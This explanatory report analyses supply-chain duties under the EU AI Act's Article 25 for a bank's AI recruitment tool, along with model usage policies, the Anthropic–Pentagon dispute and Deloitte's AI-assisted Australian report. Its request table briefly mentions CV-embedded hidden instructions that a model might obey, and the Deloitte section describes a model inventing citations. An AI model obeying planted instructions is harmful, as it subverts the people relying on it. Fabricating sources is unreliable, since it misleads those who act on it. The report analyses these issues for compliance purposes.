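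The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this information. Developers that sign the Code commit to keeping the documentation up to date, but firms that build on a model do not receive every item. Developers disclose some items only to the AI Office or national authorities, and only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025, relevant chapter hosted on an Italian legal website). One such purpose is to check a high-risk system whose provider did not make the underlying model. The authority that inspects the ranking tool may therefore see facts about the model that the consultancy had not seen when it declared the tool compliant.

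The form is also general. Developers complete it for all their general-purpose models, whatever their customers build, so it is unlikely to cover details such as how a model treats a gap in a CV. Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for a high-risk system but expects some duties to require more.

### What the first provider of a system must hand over

Article 25(2) applies when one firm takes over the role of provider from another, as the bank would if it bought a general-purpose office assistant and set it up to rank applicants. The assistant's vendor would still know the product far better than the bank would.

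The vendor must then cooperate closely with the bank and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the requirements on providers;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

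The second item may be the most useful, because it obliges the vendor to disclose problems that the bank would not have known to ask about. The third is the hardest to interpret, because "targeted" access could mean a test account or a chance to run the bank's own tests on components that customers cannot normally reach. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations and were not in any institution's prior mandate. None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains the changes, although recitals normally explain the purpose of a rule.

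A&O Shearman says the handover applies when another provider modifies or integrates a system. Article 25(2) is narrower, because it binds only the first provider of a *system*. The consultancy started from a model, so it probably has no claim under the article.

### If the vendor has ruled out high-risk use

The vendor does not have to hand over the information if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The article does not prescribe where or how the vendor must specify this, so a sentence in its standard terms may be enough. Adding that sentence takes little effort, and the vendor can still sell the assistant to banks.

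If the bank builds the ranking tool despite the exclusion, it still becomes the provider, because that depends on what the bank does with the assistant. It takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right under Article 25(2) to the vendor's documents. It would have to base its conformity assessment on public information and its own tests, and it could not properly sign the declaration if these failed to show that the tool met every requirement.

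A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. For a bank with a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum is €120 million. The bank may also have broken the vendor's terms, and the vendor could then cut off its access. An integrator should therefore look for such an exclusion before choosing a product.

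A drafting problem might make the exclusion riskier for the vendor. Under the exception, "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph also releases the vendor from its role as provider. On a literal reading, a vendor that ruled out high-risk use would remain a provider of the bank's system. But the exception goes on to mention only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, and A&O Shearman reads it as removing only that duty, so the bank should not rely on the literal reading.

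There is a reasonable case for letting vendors opt out, because a firm that sells a cheap writing assistant cannot prepare compliance files for every use its customers might invent. But Article 25(2) also lets a vendor opt out if its terms forbid use in recruitment while its sales staff demonstrate CV screening. For Article 25(4), Schnurr proposes denying the benefit of such a declaration to a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk use, or that knew of the use and accepted it. The same condition would make sense for Article 25(2).

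### The written agreement

Article 25(4) matters most to the consultancy. The provider of a high-risk system and each third party whose product it uses or integrates must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The standard is the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The earlier wording, which myctrl.tools' *Article 25.4* reproduces, listed systems, tools, services, components and processes. The 2026 amendment added AI models, so a developer can no longer argue that a model falls outside the list. Article 25(4) has no exemption like the one in Article 25(2).

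DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to use supplier contracts to allocate responsibility for documentation, testing, logging, model updates, failure modes and audit rights, among other things. In its example, an integrator has customised an insurance claims tool that runs on a third party's model, and the buyer needs to know who can explain the model, who controls its updates and who will support the conformity assessment.

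The Act does not provide default terms for firms that cannot agree. A large reseller could offer the consultancy its standard documentation and decline to negotiate further, and the two would then disagree about whether that was enough. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the market surveillance authority. The consultancy could do so, but it may need an answer long before the authority reaches one.

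According to INNOQ's *Article 53*, developers of open-source models are exempt from the standard documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from its written-agreement requirement, but expressly not general-purpose models. The developer of an open model may therefore owe nobody the standard documentation but still owe a written agreement to every firm that builds a high-risk system on the model, including firms that downloaded it without telling the developer. If the consultancy rented an open model through the reseller, it could sign an agreement with the reseller. If it downloaded the model instead, it might find nobody willing to sign, but it could test the model more thoroughly and nobody else could change the version it was using.

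### Direct agreements or information passed link by link

The consultancy's supplier is a reseller, which is itself supplied by the developer, and Article 25(4) does not explain how information should pass along this chain. Schnurr compares two designs. Under direct agreements, the consultancy would sign with both the reseller and the developer. Under a link-by-link design, it would sign only with the reseller, which would get the necessary information from the developer and pass it on.

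Schnurr concedes that the wording of Article 25(4) points towards direct agreements, but prefers the link-by-link design for practical reasons. A firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify or one that doesn't know its product is in use. Passing information along existing contracts requires fewer agreements and uses each firm's knowledge of its own suppliers. This design also adapts more easily when a supplier changes, and suppliers have a commercial reason to answer their own customers. Schnurr finds some legal support in Recital 88, which refers to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system.

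The main weakness is that, while Article 25(4) obliges the reseller to help the consultancy, only the reseller's own contract obliges the developer to help the reseller. Schnurr acknowledges this and asks for official guidance on how far up the chain the duties should extend. Information may also get lost between the developer and the consultancy. The consultancy might ask how the model treats career breaks and get back a general statement about fairness, because nobody at the reseller understood why the question mattered.

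Schnurr would also limit duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, requirements meant for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services that happened to be part of one. This is a fair concern, but the limit would release the model developer from any duty to the consultancy under Article 25(4). It might also release the reseller, since an ordinary cloud account is not obviously a contract about a recruitment tool.

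A supplier covered by the rule could still decline some requests. Schnurr would let the consultancy ask only for what it needs to meet a specific duty, and would let it ask for more about inputs that affect the system's risks more. These limits are meant to stop broad or speculative requests from crowding out legitimate ones. The test is sensible but fits badly with the rule about direct contracts. The model probably influences the ranking more than any other input the consultancy buys, yet that rule would let the model's developer refuse every request.

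Microsoft was among the member companies that gave CERRE's series support or input, though CERRE states that the members bear no responsibility for the content. Microsoft sells access to other firms' models through its cloud service and builds its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, so it would receive many of the requests that the paper proposes to limit. The practical case for the link-by-link design is strong regardless of who funded the work, but Microsoft's interest is a reason to be more sceptical about limiting requests to direct contracts.

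### An agent that chooses outside services as it runs

Suppose the consultancy turns the ranking tool into an agent that checks candidates' qualifications. When an applicant has a degree from a university the bank does not know, the agent searches the web, opens a page about the university and perhaps calls a translation service. Nobody selected these services in advance, and the agent may use different ones for the next applicant.

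The link-by-link design fails because there is no contract through which to pass information. Neither the consultancy nor its suppliers can sign contracts with services they cannot list, so direct agreements would fail too. The search engine's operator sees only an ordinary query and doesn't know that it is part of a hiring decision. If the page wrongly describes the university as unaccredited, the applicant is ranked lower, and no agreement obliges anyone to report or correct the mistake.

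The law is also unclear. Article 25(4) covers services that a high-risk system uses, and the agent uses the search engine. The exception for open-source licences does not apply merely because the search is free. On a literal reading, the consultancy needs a written agreement with the operator of every service the agent might call, which Schnurr considers infeasible. Limiting the requirement to direct contracts would remove the legal problem by excluding these services, but they could still affect the ranking just as much.

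The consultancy cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that the agent chose the service. The European Commission considers that the Act's rules for systems and models also apply to agents. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the draft guidelines on classification cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The consultancy therefore has to manage this risk in the tool's design. It can restrict the agent to approved services, sign agreements with the most important ones, record every call and answer, and test what happens when an answer is wrong or missing. With this restriction, the agent would sometimes miss a fact that an open search would have found. When it can't find a fact, it should ask a recruiter instead of lowering the candidate's rank.

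### The consultancy's request list

Schnurr proposes categories of information for each of the provider's main duties. Applied to the bank's tool, they give a list like this:

| Item | Who holds it | Duty it serves | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses, including whether recruitment is allowed | Developer, reseller | Risk management | Choose another model before building anything |
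| Risks the developer has tested for, and the scope of those tests | Developer | Risk management | Test the finished tool for the same risks and document what remains unknown |
| General content of the training data, known gaps, results of bias checks | Developer | Data governance | Use the public summary of training content; ask for confirmation from an independent reviewer |
| How accuracy varies by language, document length and group of people | Developer | Accuracy | Run matched applications through the tool; exclude vacancies where it performs badly |
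| Known vulnerabilities, such as hidden instructions in a CV that the model might obey | Developer, reseller | Robustness and cybersecurity | Commission an attack test; remove hidden text before the model reads a CV |
| Filters or instructions that the reseller adds | Reseller | Risk management | Ask for a service without them, or change reseller |
| Advance notice of new versions | Developer, reseller | Monitoring after launch | Stay on a fixed version if possible; rerun a standard set of applications regularly |
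| Logs of requests and answers | Reseller | Record-keeping | Record them inside the tool |
| Serious incidents in other systems that use the model | Developer | Incident reporting | Follow public incident databases, which depend largely on users' reports |

The consultancy can replace the reseller's logs almost completely by keeping its own, but it has no real substitute for the developer's knowledge of incidents elsewhere. Because the consultancy cannot ask about an incident it has not heard of, the agreement should require suppliers to send that information, along with notice of new versions, without waiting for a request.

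Before it accepts a refusal, the consultancy should explain which duty it needs the information for and why its own tests are not enough. It should ask for something specific, such as any results on how the model compares CVs with and without career breaks, because the supplier can much more easily dismiss a request for "all safety evaluations" as speculative. If the supplier still refuses and no substitute for the information will do, the consultancy should change supplier or tell the bank that it cannot declare the tool compliant.

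If putting its logo on the product made the bank the provider, the bank would send the list to the consultancy, which would supply the information about its own work and ask the reseller for the rest. The bank should then add two items to the list, the ranking criteria and the instructions given to the model, because the consultancy holds both.

### Trade secrets

A supplier might refuse to provide some items, claiming they are trade secrets. Article 25(5) preserves the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, and the written agreement comes under paragraph 4. This may be a drafting error, and Recital 88 says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. In any case, the Act does not make confidentiality a general excuse for refusing to sign an agreement.

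Schnurr suggests choosing how to share information according to how sensitive it is. The developer can publish general facts about the model and share test results under a non-disclosure agreement. It could show the most sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or to a trusted third party that confirms the relevant facts to the consultancy. The firms can arrange third-party review by contract. Sending information to a regulator instead of the provider is legally harder, because Article 25(4) is meant to enable the provider itself to comply. Doing so would also leave the consultancy responsible for a weakness it had no way of knowing about.

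### Template clauses

Firms can start from a few existing templates instead of drafting an agreement from scratch. The most detailed official one is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which supports public bodies that buy AI systems. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the clauses are not binding, and the document states that it is not an official Commission position.

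A private bank could borrow many of these clauses for its contract with the consultancy. They require the supplier to hand over technical documentation and instructions, test the system in the buyer's environment on request, and correct it if it stops meeting the requirements. The supplier must also keep the logs it controls and deliver them when the contract ends. Optional clauses give the buyer real-time access to logs and help explaining individual decisions, including access to source code and data sets.

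The clauses are less useful between the consultancy and the reseller. The clauses' data section assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets used in development, but neither the consultancy nor the reseller has seen the model's training data. If the consultancy signed that section unchanged, it would be making promises about data that only the developer could check. Before the Act was final, Sanchez-Graells argued in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that trustworthy AI would take much more than reliance on model clauses. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a template for the private sector, includes a clause on third-party suppliers to providers, but it predates the 2026 changes to Article 25.

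The AI Office may develop voluntary model contract terms for agreements under Article 25(4) and would have to publish them free of charge. It does not appear to have done so yet, and the European Commission's *Recital 90* says only that the Commission "could" develop them. The 2026 amendment did not change this power, so the provision still lists tools, services, components and processes but not AI models. The AI Office could still cover a model by treating it as a component. For now, the consultancy can attach the developer's completed documentation form to its contract with the reseller and add the unanswered items from its own list, with a date for each answer.

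## Passing the model developer's usage rules down the chain

To use a model from one of the large American developers, the consultancy has to accept that developer's usage policy, which also covers what the bank's recruiters later do with the tool. The recruiters haven't signed anything with the developer, so the rules reach them only if the consultancy writes them into its contract with the bank (in a "flow-down clause") and the bank turns them into instructions for its staff.

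### What the policies allow in recruitment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let customers use their models in hiring, but they set different conditions.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists screening, ranking and rejecting job candidates as high-risk uses. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone uses it to make a decision. The applicant must also be told clearly that AI helped to produce the recommendation, but need not be told which model.

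The review condition is harder to meet than it may look. If 300 people apply for a vacancy and the recruiters read only the top 20 applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 280 without human review. The policy exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation, so a tool that only summarised CVs would probably avoid both conditions, but one that produced a ranked list probably would not.

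OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. They contain no general duty to tell applicants that AI is being used. They also ban evaluating or classifying people by their personal traits, including by profiling. Read literally, this ban could cover almost any tool that ranks applicants. That reading is probably wrong, because the employment rule implies that OpenAI accepts such tools if a person reviews the results. The consultancy should still ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing, since it could lose access to OpenAI's models if it guesses wrong.

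Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, is the shortest of the three. It prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights, for example in employment. It has no disclosure rule either. Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

Some uses are still banned even with a human reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the consultancy could not add a feature that scores how enthusiastic candidates look on video. A recruiter who asked the tool which candidates were likely to take parental leave would probably break Anthropic's rule against discrimination and OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes.

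A bank whose tool runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, already has to follow Anthropic's rule on disclosure to applicants. The AI Act's disclosure rule does not apply until December 2027, more than a year from now.

### Renting a model from a reseller or downloading it

A cloud platform that offers another firm's model adds its own rules, but it isn't always the seller. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out the terms for models that customers rent through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Anthropic, not AWS, sells the Claude models there, and customers who use them accept Anthropic's own terms, in a version dated 18 August 2025. If the consultancy chose Claude on Bedrock, it would have a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS, perhaps without anyone there having noticed.

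AWS adds its own rules to the model developer's. Its service terms, updated on 11 May (AWS, 2026; a newer version is dated 13 October), require customers who use its AI services, including third-party models, to follow its Responsible AI Policy. That policy covers decisions to hire or dismiss people. Customers must assess the risks of their use and add suitable human oversight and testing. AWS can ask them how they intend to use the service and whether they comply.

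AWS itself sells the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, subject to the models' own licences. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3 models under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. A firm that passes the model on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files it has changed. The licence has no usage policy, so it gives the consultancy no conditions on recruitment to pass on.

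The consultancy could therefore use the same Qwen model under two sets of rules. If it rents the model from AWS, AWS's rule on hiring decisions applies. If it downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, no supplier's usage policy applies, and only the law and the bank's contract limit what the tool may do. (Some open-weight licences are stricter. Meta's Llama licences, for example, incorporate an acceptable use policy.)

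### What the integrator must impose on its customers

The commercial terms determine who is responsible when somebody breaks the usage policy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, require "Customer and its Users" to follow the policy when using the service. "Users" includes the customer's own customers and their end users. In the example, the consultancy is the customer, and the bank and its recruiters are users.

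If a recruiter misuses the tool, Anthropic would find it hard to sue the bank for breaking terms that only the consultancy accepted, but it can act against the consultancy.

The wording of this duty varies in strength:

- An older version of the Bedrock terms from Anthropic required only "reasonable efforts" to make customers and end users comply. A consultancy that tried and failed could satisfy that.
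- The Services Agreement that OpenAI issued on 1 May 2025 said that the customer would not "permit" end users to break its policies. It also made the customer responsible for everything end users did through the customer's application.
- Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* say that the customer "will ensure" that end users keep to certain limits, such as using a preview product only for testing. On its face, this makes the customer answer for the result, however hard it tried.

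ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's current agreement to 1 January 2026.

Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement required an integrator to copy the usage policy into its own contracts. Anthropic does require something similar for Claude for Work, its product for companies' own staff. An archived version of its *Service Specific Terms* required the employer to tell users that the policy applied. An integrator that builds its own product on the model needs a flow-down clause, which binds its clients to the policy, mainly to protect itself, because it is responsible for what those clients do.

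Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required firms to get its approval before giving other people direct access to its models. Building a model into an application does not by itself trigger this rule, so the ranking tool should not need approval. If the consultancy also gave the bank's staff an open chat window to the same model, it should first check whether it needs approval.

| Rules | Examples of outright bans | Condition for recruitment | Integrator's duty for its customers | Developer's or reseller's remedy |
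|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy of 20 November 2026; agreement of 1 May 2025, since replaced) | Developing weapons, inferring emotions at work | Human review | Not permit end users to break the policy | Suspend an end user or the whole service |
| Anthropic (policy of 12 November 2026; terms of 17 June 2025) | Developing weapons, tracking people without consent | Review by a qualified person; tell the applicant | Users may use the service only within the policy | Warn, limit, suspend or terminate |
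| Google (policy of 17 December 2024) | Tracking people without consent, malware | Human supervision | Depends on the product's terms | Remove content or disable access |
| AWS (terms of 11 May 2026, since updated) | Lethal weapon functions without human authorisation | Risk assessment, human oversight, testing | Customer answers for compliance and, with its end users, for decisions | Remove content or suspend the service |
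| Qwen3 (Apache License 2.0, January 2004) | None | None | Pass on the licence and notices with any copy | Sue over breach of the licence; no means of switching off a downloaded copy |

### When one client breaks the rules

Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, but accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a narrower first step. OpenAI could ask the customer to close a single end user's account, and could close the account itself if the customer did not act promptly. OpenAI could also suspend a customer that broke its policies, as it did with the toymaker FoloToy in 2025.

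AWS normally gives a customer two business days to remove prohibited content before AWS removes it or suspends the service. It can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens the service. According to ConductAtlas, a breach by a Google Cloud customer or its end users can lead to removal of content or loss of access.

These powers make shared accounts risky. If the consultancy ran tools for five clients through one account, misuse by one client could lead the developer to cut off all five. Separate accounts would make it easier to cut off only the client at fault. The developer could still suspend the consultancy itself if it had encouraged the misuse.

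Suspension is also a poor remedy for the applicants. It stops the tool from rejecting more people, but the bank's earlier decisions stand, and the developer has no contractual duty to notify the people the tool rejected.

### From the developer to the bank's recruiters

If the tool runs on Claude through Bedrock, the rules have to pass through three agreements:

| Step | What carries the rules | How it can fail |
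|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and AWS to the consultancy | Terms accepted when the consultancy opens the account and uses the model | An engineer accepts them and nobody tells the people who design the tool |
| Consultancy to bank | A flow-down clause in their contract | The contract has no such clause, or only a list of links |
| Bank to recruiters | Staff rules, training, instructions in the tool | The recruiters hear that a person must be "involved", but not what they have to review |

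Software firms pass the developer's rules on to their customers in different ways. Hyland, which makes document-management software, states in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) that models on Bedrock are subject to AWS's terms and the model's own terms, and links to both. IPsoft, an AI company, links in a contract to the policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere and tells customers that these "may apply" to them. The contract refers to PaLM, a model family Google has since replaced. DataRobot (2026), which sells a platform for building AI systems, instead binds customers and users to its own 42-page policy, which it updates when its suppliers' restrictions change.

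The last approach takes more work for the vendor, but it is the most likely to get the rules to a recruiter. If the vendor says only that a policy "may apply", the bank has to work out whether it does. If the vendor sends a list of links, the bank also has to find the two paragraphs about hiring among rules on malware, elections and nuclear weapons.

Rules can also fail to pass down the chain when a policy changes after the parties have signed. In 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The ranking tool shows its output to the bank's recruiters, so the consultancy could reasonably have concluded that they did not apply. The November 2026 policy has no such limit and covers anyone who uses the products to rank candidates. Although it has signed nothing new, the bank must now ensure that somebody reviews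 the rankings and that applicants know about the AI.

A clause like Hyland's handles policy changes by linking to pages that the suppliers keep up to date. But the bank then agrees to future rules it has not seen and may not notice when they are published. If the contract instead attached a copy of the policy, the bank would know what it had agreed to, but the copy could be out of date within months.

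It is safer to write the rules that matter as specific duties and to make the consultancy responsible for reporting changes. For this tool, the bank would agree to have a trained recruiter review every rejection that relies on the ranking, to mention the AI in the job advert, and not to let anyone use the tool to infer emotions or sensitive attributes. The consultancy would tell the bank about any relevant change before it takes effect. It would also tell the bank before switching models, because moving from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's would add the duty to inform applicants.

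If the bank held the cloud account itself, it would be the developer's direct customer, with no middle step. But the consultancy's staff might still set up the account. Anthropic's terms forbid anyone from accepting them on behalf of an organisation without authority to bind it, so the bank should have one of its own managers accept them.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began with a similar chain. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company that builds software for the military, announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's platform on AWS. Palantir was the integrator, with the agencies as its clients.

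Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the department from July 2025, worth up to $200 million. The dispute shows what happens when a client refuses a developer's rules, but because of that agreement it is not a pure test of whether an integrator can pass those rules on to a client.

In February 2026, American newspapers reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not comment on whether its model had been used in any specific operation. By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing over future terms. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully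 autonomous weapons.

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk". The government could instead have ended the contract and bought another model. The Defense Department formally notified Anthropic in early March. The label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems or let an enemy into them, and it restricts what the department's contractors may use. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

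Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, District Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order to the agencies. In the other case, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions while it considered them.

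### What Judge Lin decided

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic in California and permanently blocked the designation there. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that Lin found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no proper notice or chance to respond, and broken the law on how agencies make decisions. Lin also ruled against eight other agencies' final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The government won on that claim for several other agencies, including the Department of Commerce and NASA, because the record showed no final decision by them.

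The government's most practical argument was that it could no longer rely on Anthropic. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyers said AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware, according to *Judge*, Huamani's (2026) report for the Associated Press. Without being able to inspect a model, the department has to rely on its maker.

Lin accepted that Claude is a "black box" but found it no riskier than any other model of its kind. She also pointed out that the government had kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage.

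The ruling protects a developer from being punished for criticising the government over limits on the use of its model, but it did not make Anthropic's usage policy binding on the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and it may end the relationship by lawful means. The outcome did not depend on whether Palantir's contract had passed Anthropic's limits on to the department.

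Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, which matters for other chains too. A developer can check an ordinary customer's use for breaches and switch off the account. In a classified system that it cannot enter, it has to rely on the refusals it trained into the model and on promises from the integrator and the client. If the client won't make that promise, the developer can only decide whether to supply the next version.

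### The Pentagon's position since the ruling

The department was already replacing Claude. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of the move to other providers, including OpenAI and Google. MeriTalk reported that defence bodies and their industrial partners had until 29 September to remove all Anthropic software from their networks.

By 22 October, Michael was saying that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. This is probably because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the second statute, which was before the Washington court. That court had left the restrictions in place, and the case was still pending in late August, when the government was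 also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

For an integrator, the removal deadline probably mattered more than the usage policy that started the dispute. A firm like Palantir can accept a developer's limits and still lose the right to use the model in its work for a client if the client objects to the developer. It then has to rebuild and retest whatever depended on that model. Before committing to a model, a consultancy that works for governments should therefore ask how quickly it could switch to another.

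### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the action against Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. It also adds limits that refer largely to existing law and policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

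This sentence is weaker than Anthropic's proposed limit because it forbids only what some other rule already restricts. If department policy allowed a weapon to select and attack targets without human control, the sentence would not prohibit it. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. But the sentence still would not forbid anything those laws and policies already allowed.

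The gap is smaller on surveillance. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording within days that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The word "intentional" leaves room for argument about data collected for another purpose. In a June statement, OpenAI (2026) also listed mass domestic surveillance among the illegal uses of its services that it prohibits. Its November usage policies require approval for any national security use, and even approved customers must keep human judgement in decisions about the use of force.

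OpenAI relied more on keeping control of the system. It said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearance. That could make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's would have been inside a system Anthropic could not enter. But this approach also depends on the department continuing to accept OpenAI's staff and safeguards when they interfere with what it wants to do.

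### Who should set the limits

Part of Anthropic's case is that a supplier may decide what it sells and on what conditions, and a customer that dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. The developer also knows where its model is unreliable. If it believes the model cannot safely choose targets without a person, selling it for that purpose would be irresponsible even if no law forbade it. The law can also lag behind the technology. Rules written when analysts had to read personal records one by one may permit surveillance that becomes practical only when a model can read millions of them.

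The government argues that institutions accountable to the public should set the limits on military use of AI, just as the army, rather than the manufacturer, is expected to decide where it may drive a truck. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, and courts can stop unlawful operations, but nobody elected the board of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own limits to those in law, the armed forces would have to plan around the views of private executives. A commander might also discover during an operation that the model refuses a task, or that the supplier reads an ambiguous limit differently.

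The truck comparison is weaker than it sounds because an AI developer, unlike a truck maker, keeps retraining its product and answers for how it assesses a situation. But the objection about ambiguity is a good one, since "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" need definitions, and a supplier that keeps the right to interpret those terms during an operation has considerable power over the operation.

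The supplier has the better argument before the contract is signed, when the government can still choose another supplier, but the government has the better one if the supplier tries to add or reinterpret a limit once the military depends on the product. The limits should therefore be written into the contract that the end client signs, with definitions and a quick way to settle disputes. Neither argument supports a designation that also pushes the supplier out of other firms' work.

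Some government purchases already bind the end client to the developer's usage rules. When US agencies buy through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic's terms bind the agency and its users to the usage policy, and OpenAI's agreement forbids the agency to let end users break OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

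### The proposed clause for US government contractors

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for much of the US government, proposed a different solution in March 2026. Its draft contract clause would require contractors to let the government use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. The system could not refuse to answer on the basis of the contractor's or the developer's discretionary policies. GSA published the draft for comment a few days after the Pentagon dispute became public. The clause would bind a contractor only once GSA put a final version into that firm's contract.

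The draft would also make the contractor responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance, even if it only resells or integrates another firm's model. The contractor would have to ensure that those suppliers did not train their models on government data, and report security incidents quickly. This is convenient for the government, which would need to deal with only one firm. But that firm may have no way to find out what data the developer trains on or to change what the model refuses.

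Suppose a consultancy uses Claude to build a document-search tool for a US agency. Anthropic's terms require the consultancy and its users to follow the usage policy, which forbids some uses that may be lawful. Under the GSA clause, the consultancy would promise to allow the agency any lawful use. If the agency asked for a lawful use that the policy forbids, the consultancy would have to break one of its two contracts. It could avoid this only by getting a written exception from Anthropic before signing with the agency, or by choosing a model whose licence has no such limits.

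## Hiring a consultancy and accepting its work

The bank probably cannot change the model developer's terms, but it can negotiate its contract with the consultancy. That contract has to settle how the consultancy may use AI, who checks the results, what tests the work must pass before the bank pays for it, what the consultancy hands over, and who monitors the system after the consultants leave. The same applies if the bank hires one of the model developers' own deployment companies.

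What has to be checked depends on whether the consultancy is building an AI system or using AI to produce advice. A ranking tool keeps ranking applicants after the consultants leave, so the bank has to test how it behaves and keep checking it. With a report on whether the bank's recruitment complies with the law, the main risk is that the bank acts on something false in it, so somebody has to check the report against its sources.

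In many projects, the consultancy both builds an AI tool and uses AI in its own work. A consultancy that builds a ranking tool, for example, may also use AI to write the technical documentation that the client relies on when it signs the declaration of conformity. If a model invented a test result in the documentation, the client would be declaring compliance based on a test that nobody ran.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

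The best-documented failure was in a consultancy's advice. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients, for example by suspending their payments. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) puts the fee at A$440,000. The department published Deloitte's final report, which was dated 4 July 2025.

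Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read in Deloitte's report that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes him as saying the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". (The fee in the title is in US dollars.) Rudge alerted journalists, who contacted the department on 22 August.

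Deloitte told the department the same day, 22 August, that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that neither this reply nor Deloitte's reply to the press that day mentioned AI. Five days later, a journalist asked about a quotation in the report from a judge in a leading case on "robo-debt", the government's unlawful scheme for automatically claiming back welfare payments. The report gave the quotation's source as paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

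The revised report, from September, did disclose the use of an AI tool. The department had licensed the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and ran on the department's own account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Rudge concluded that AI had done the core analysis and that nobody could trust the recommendations.

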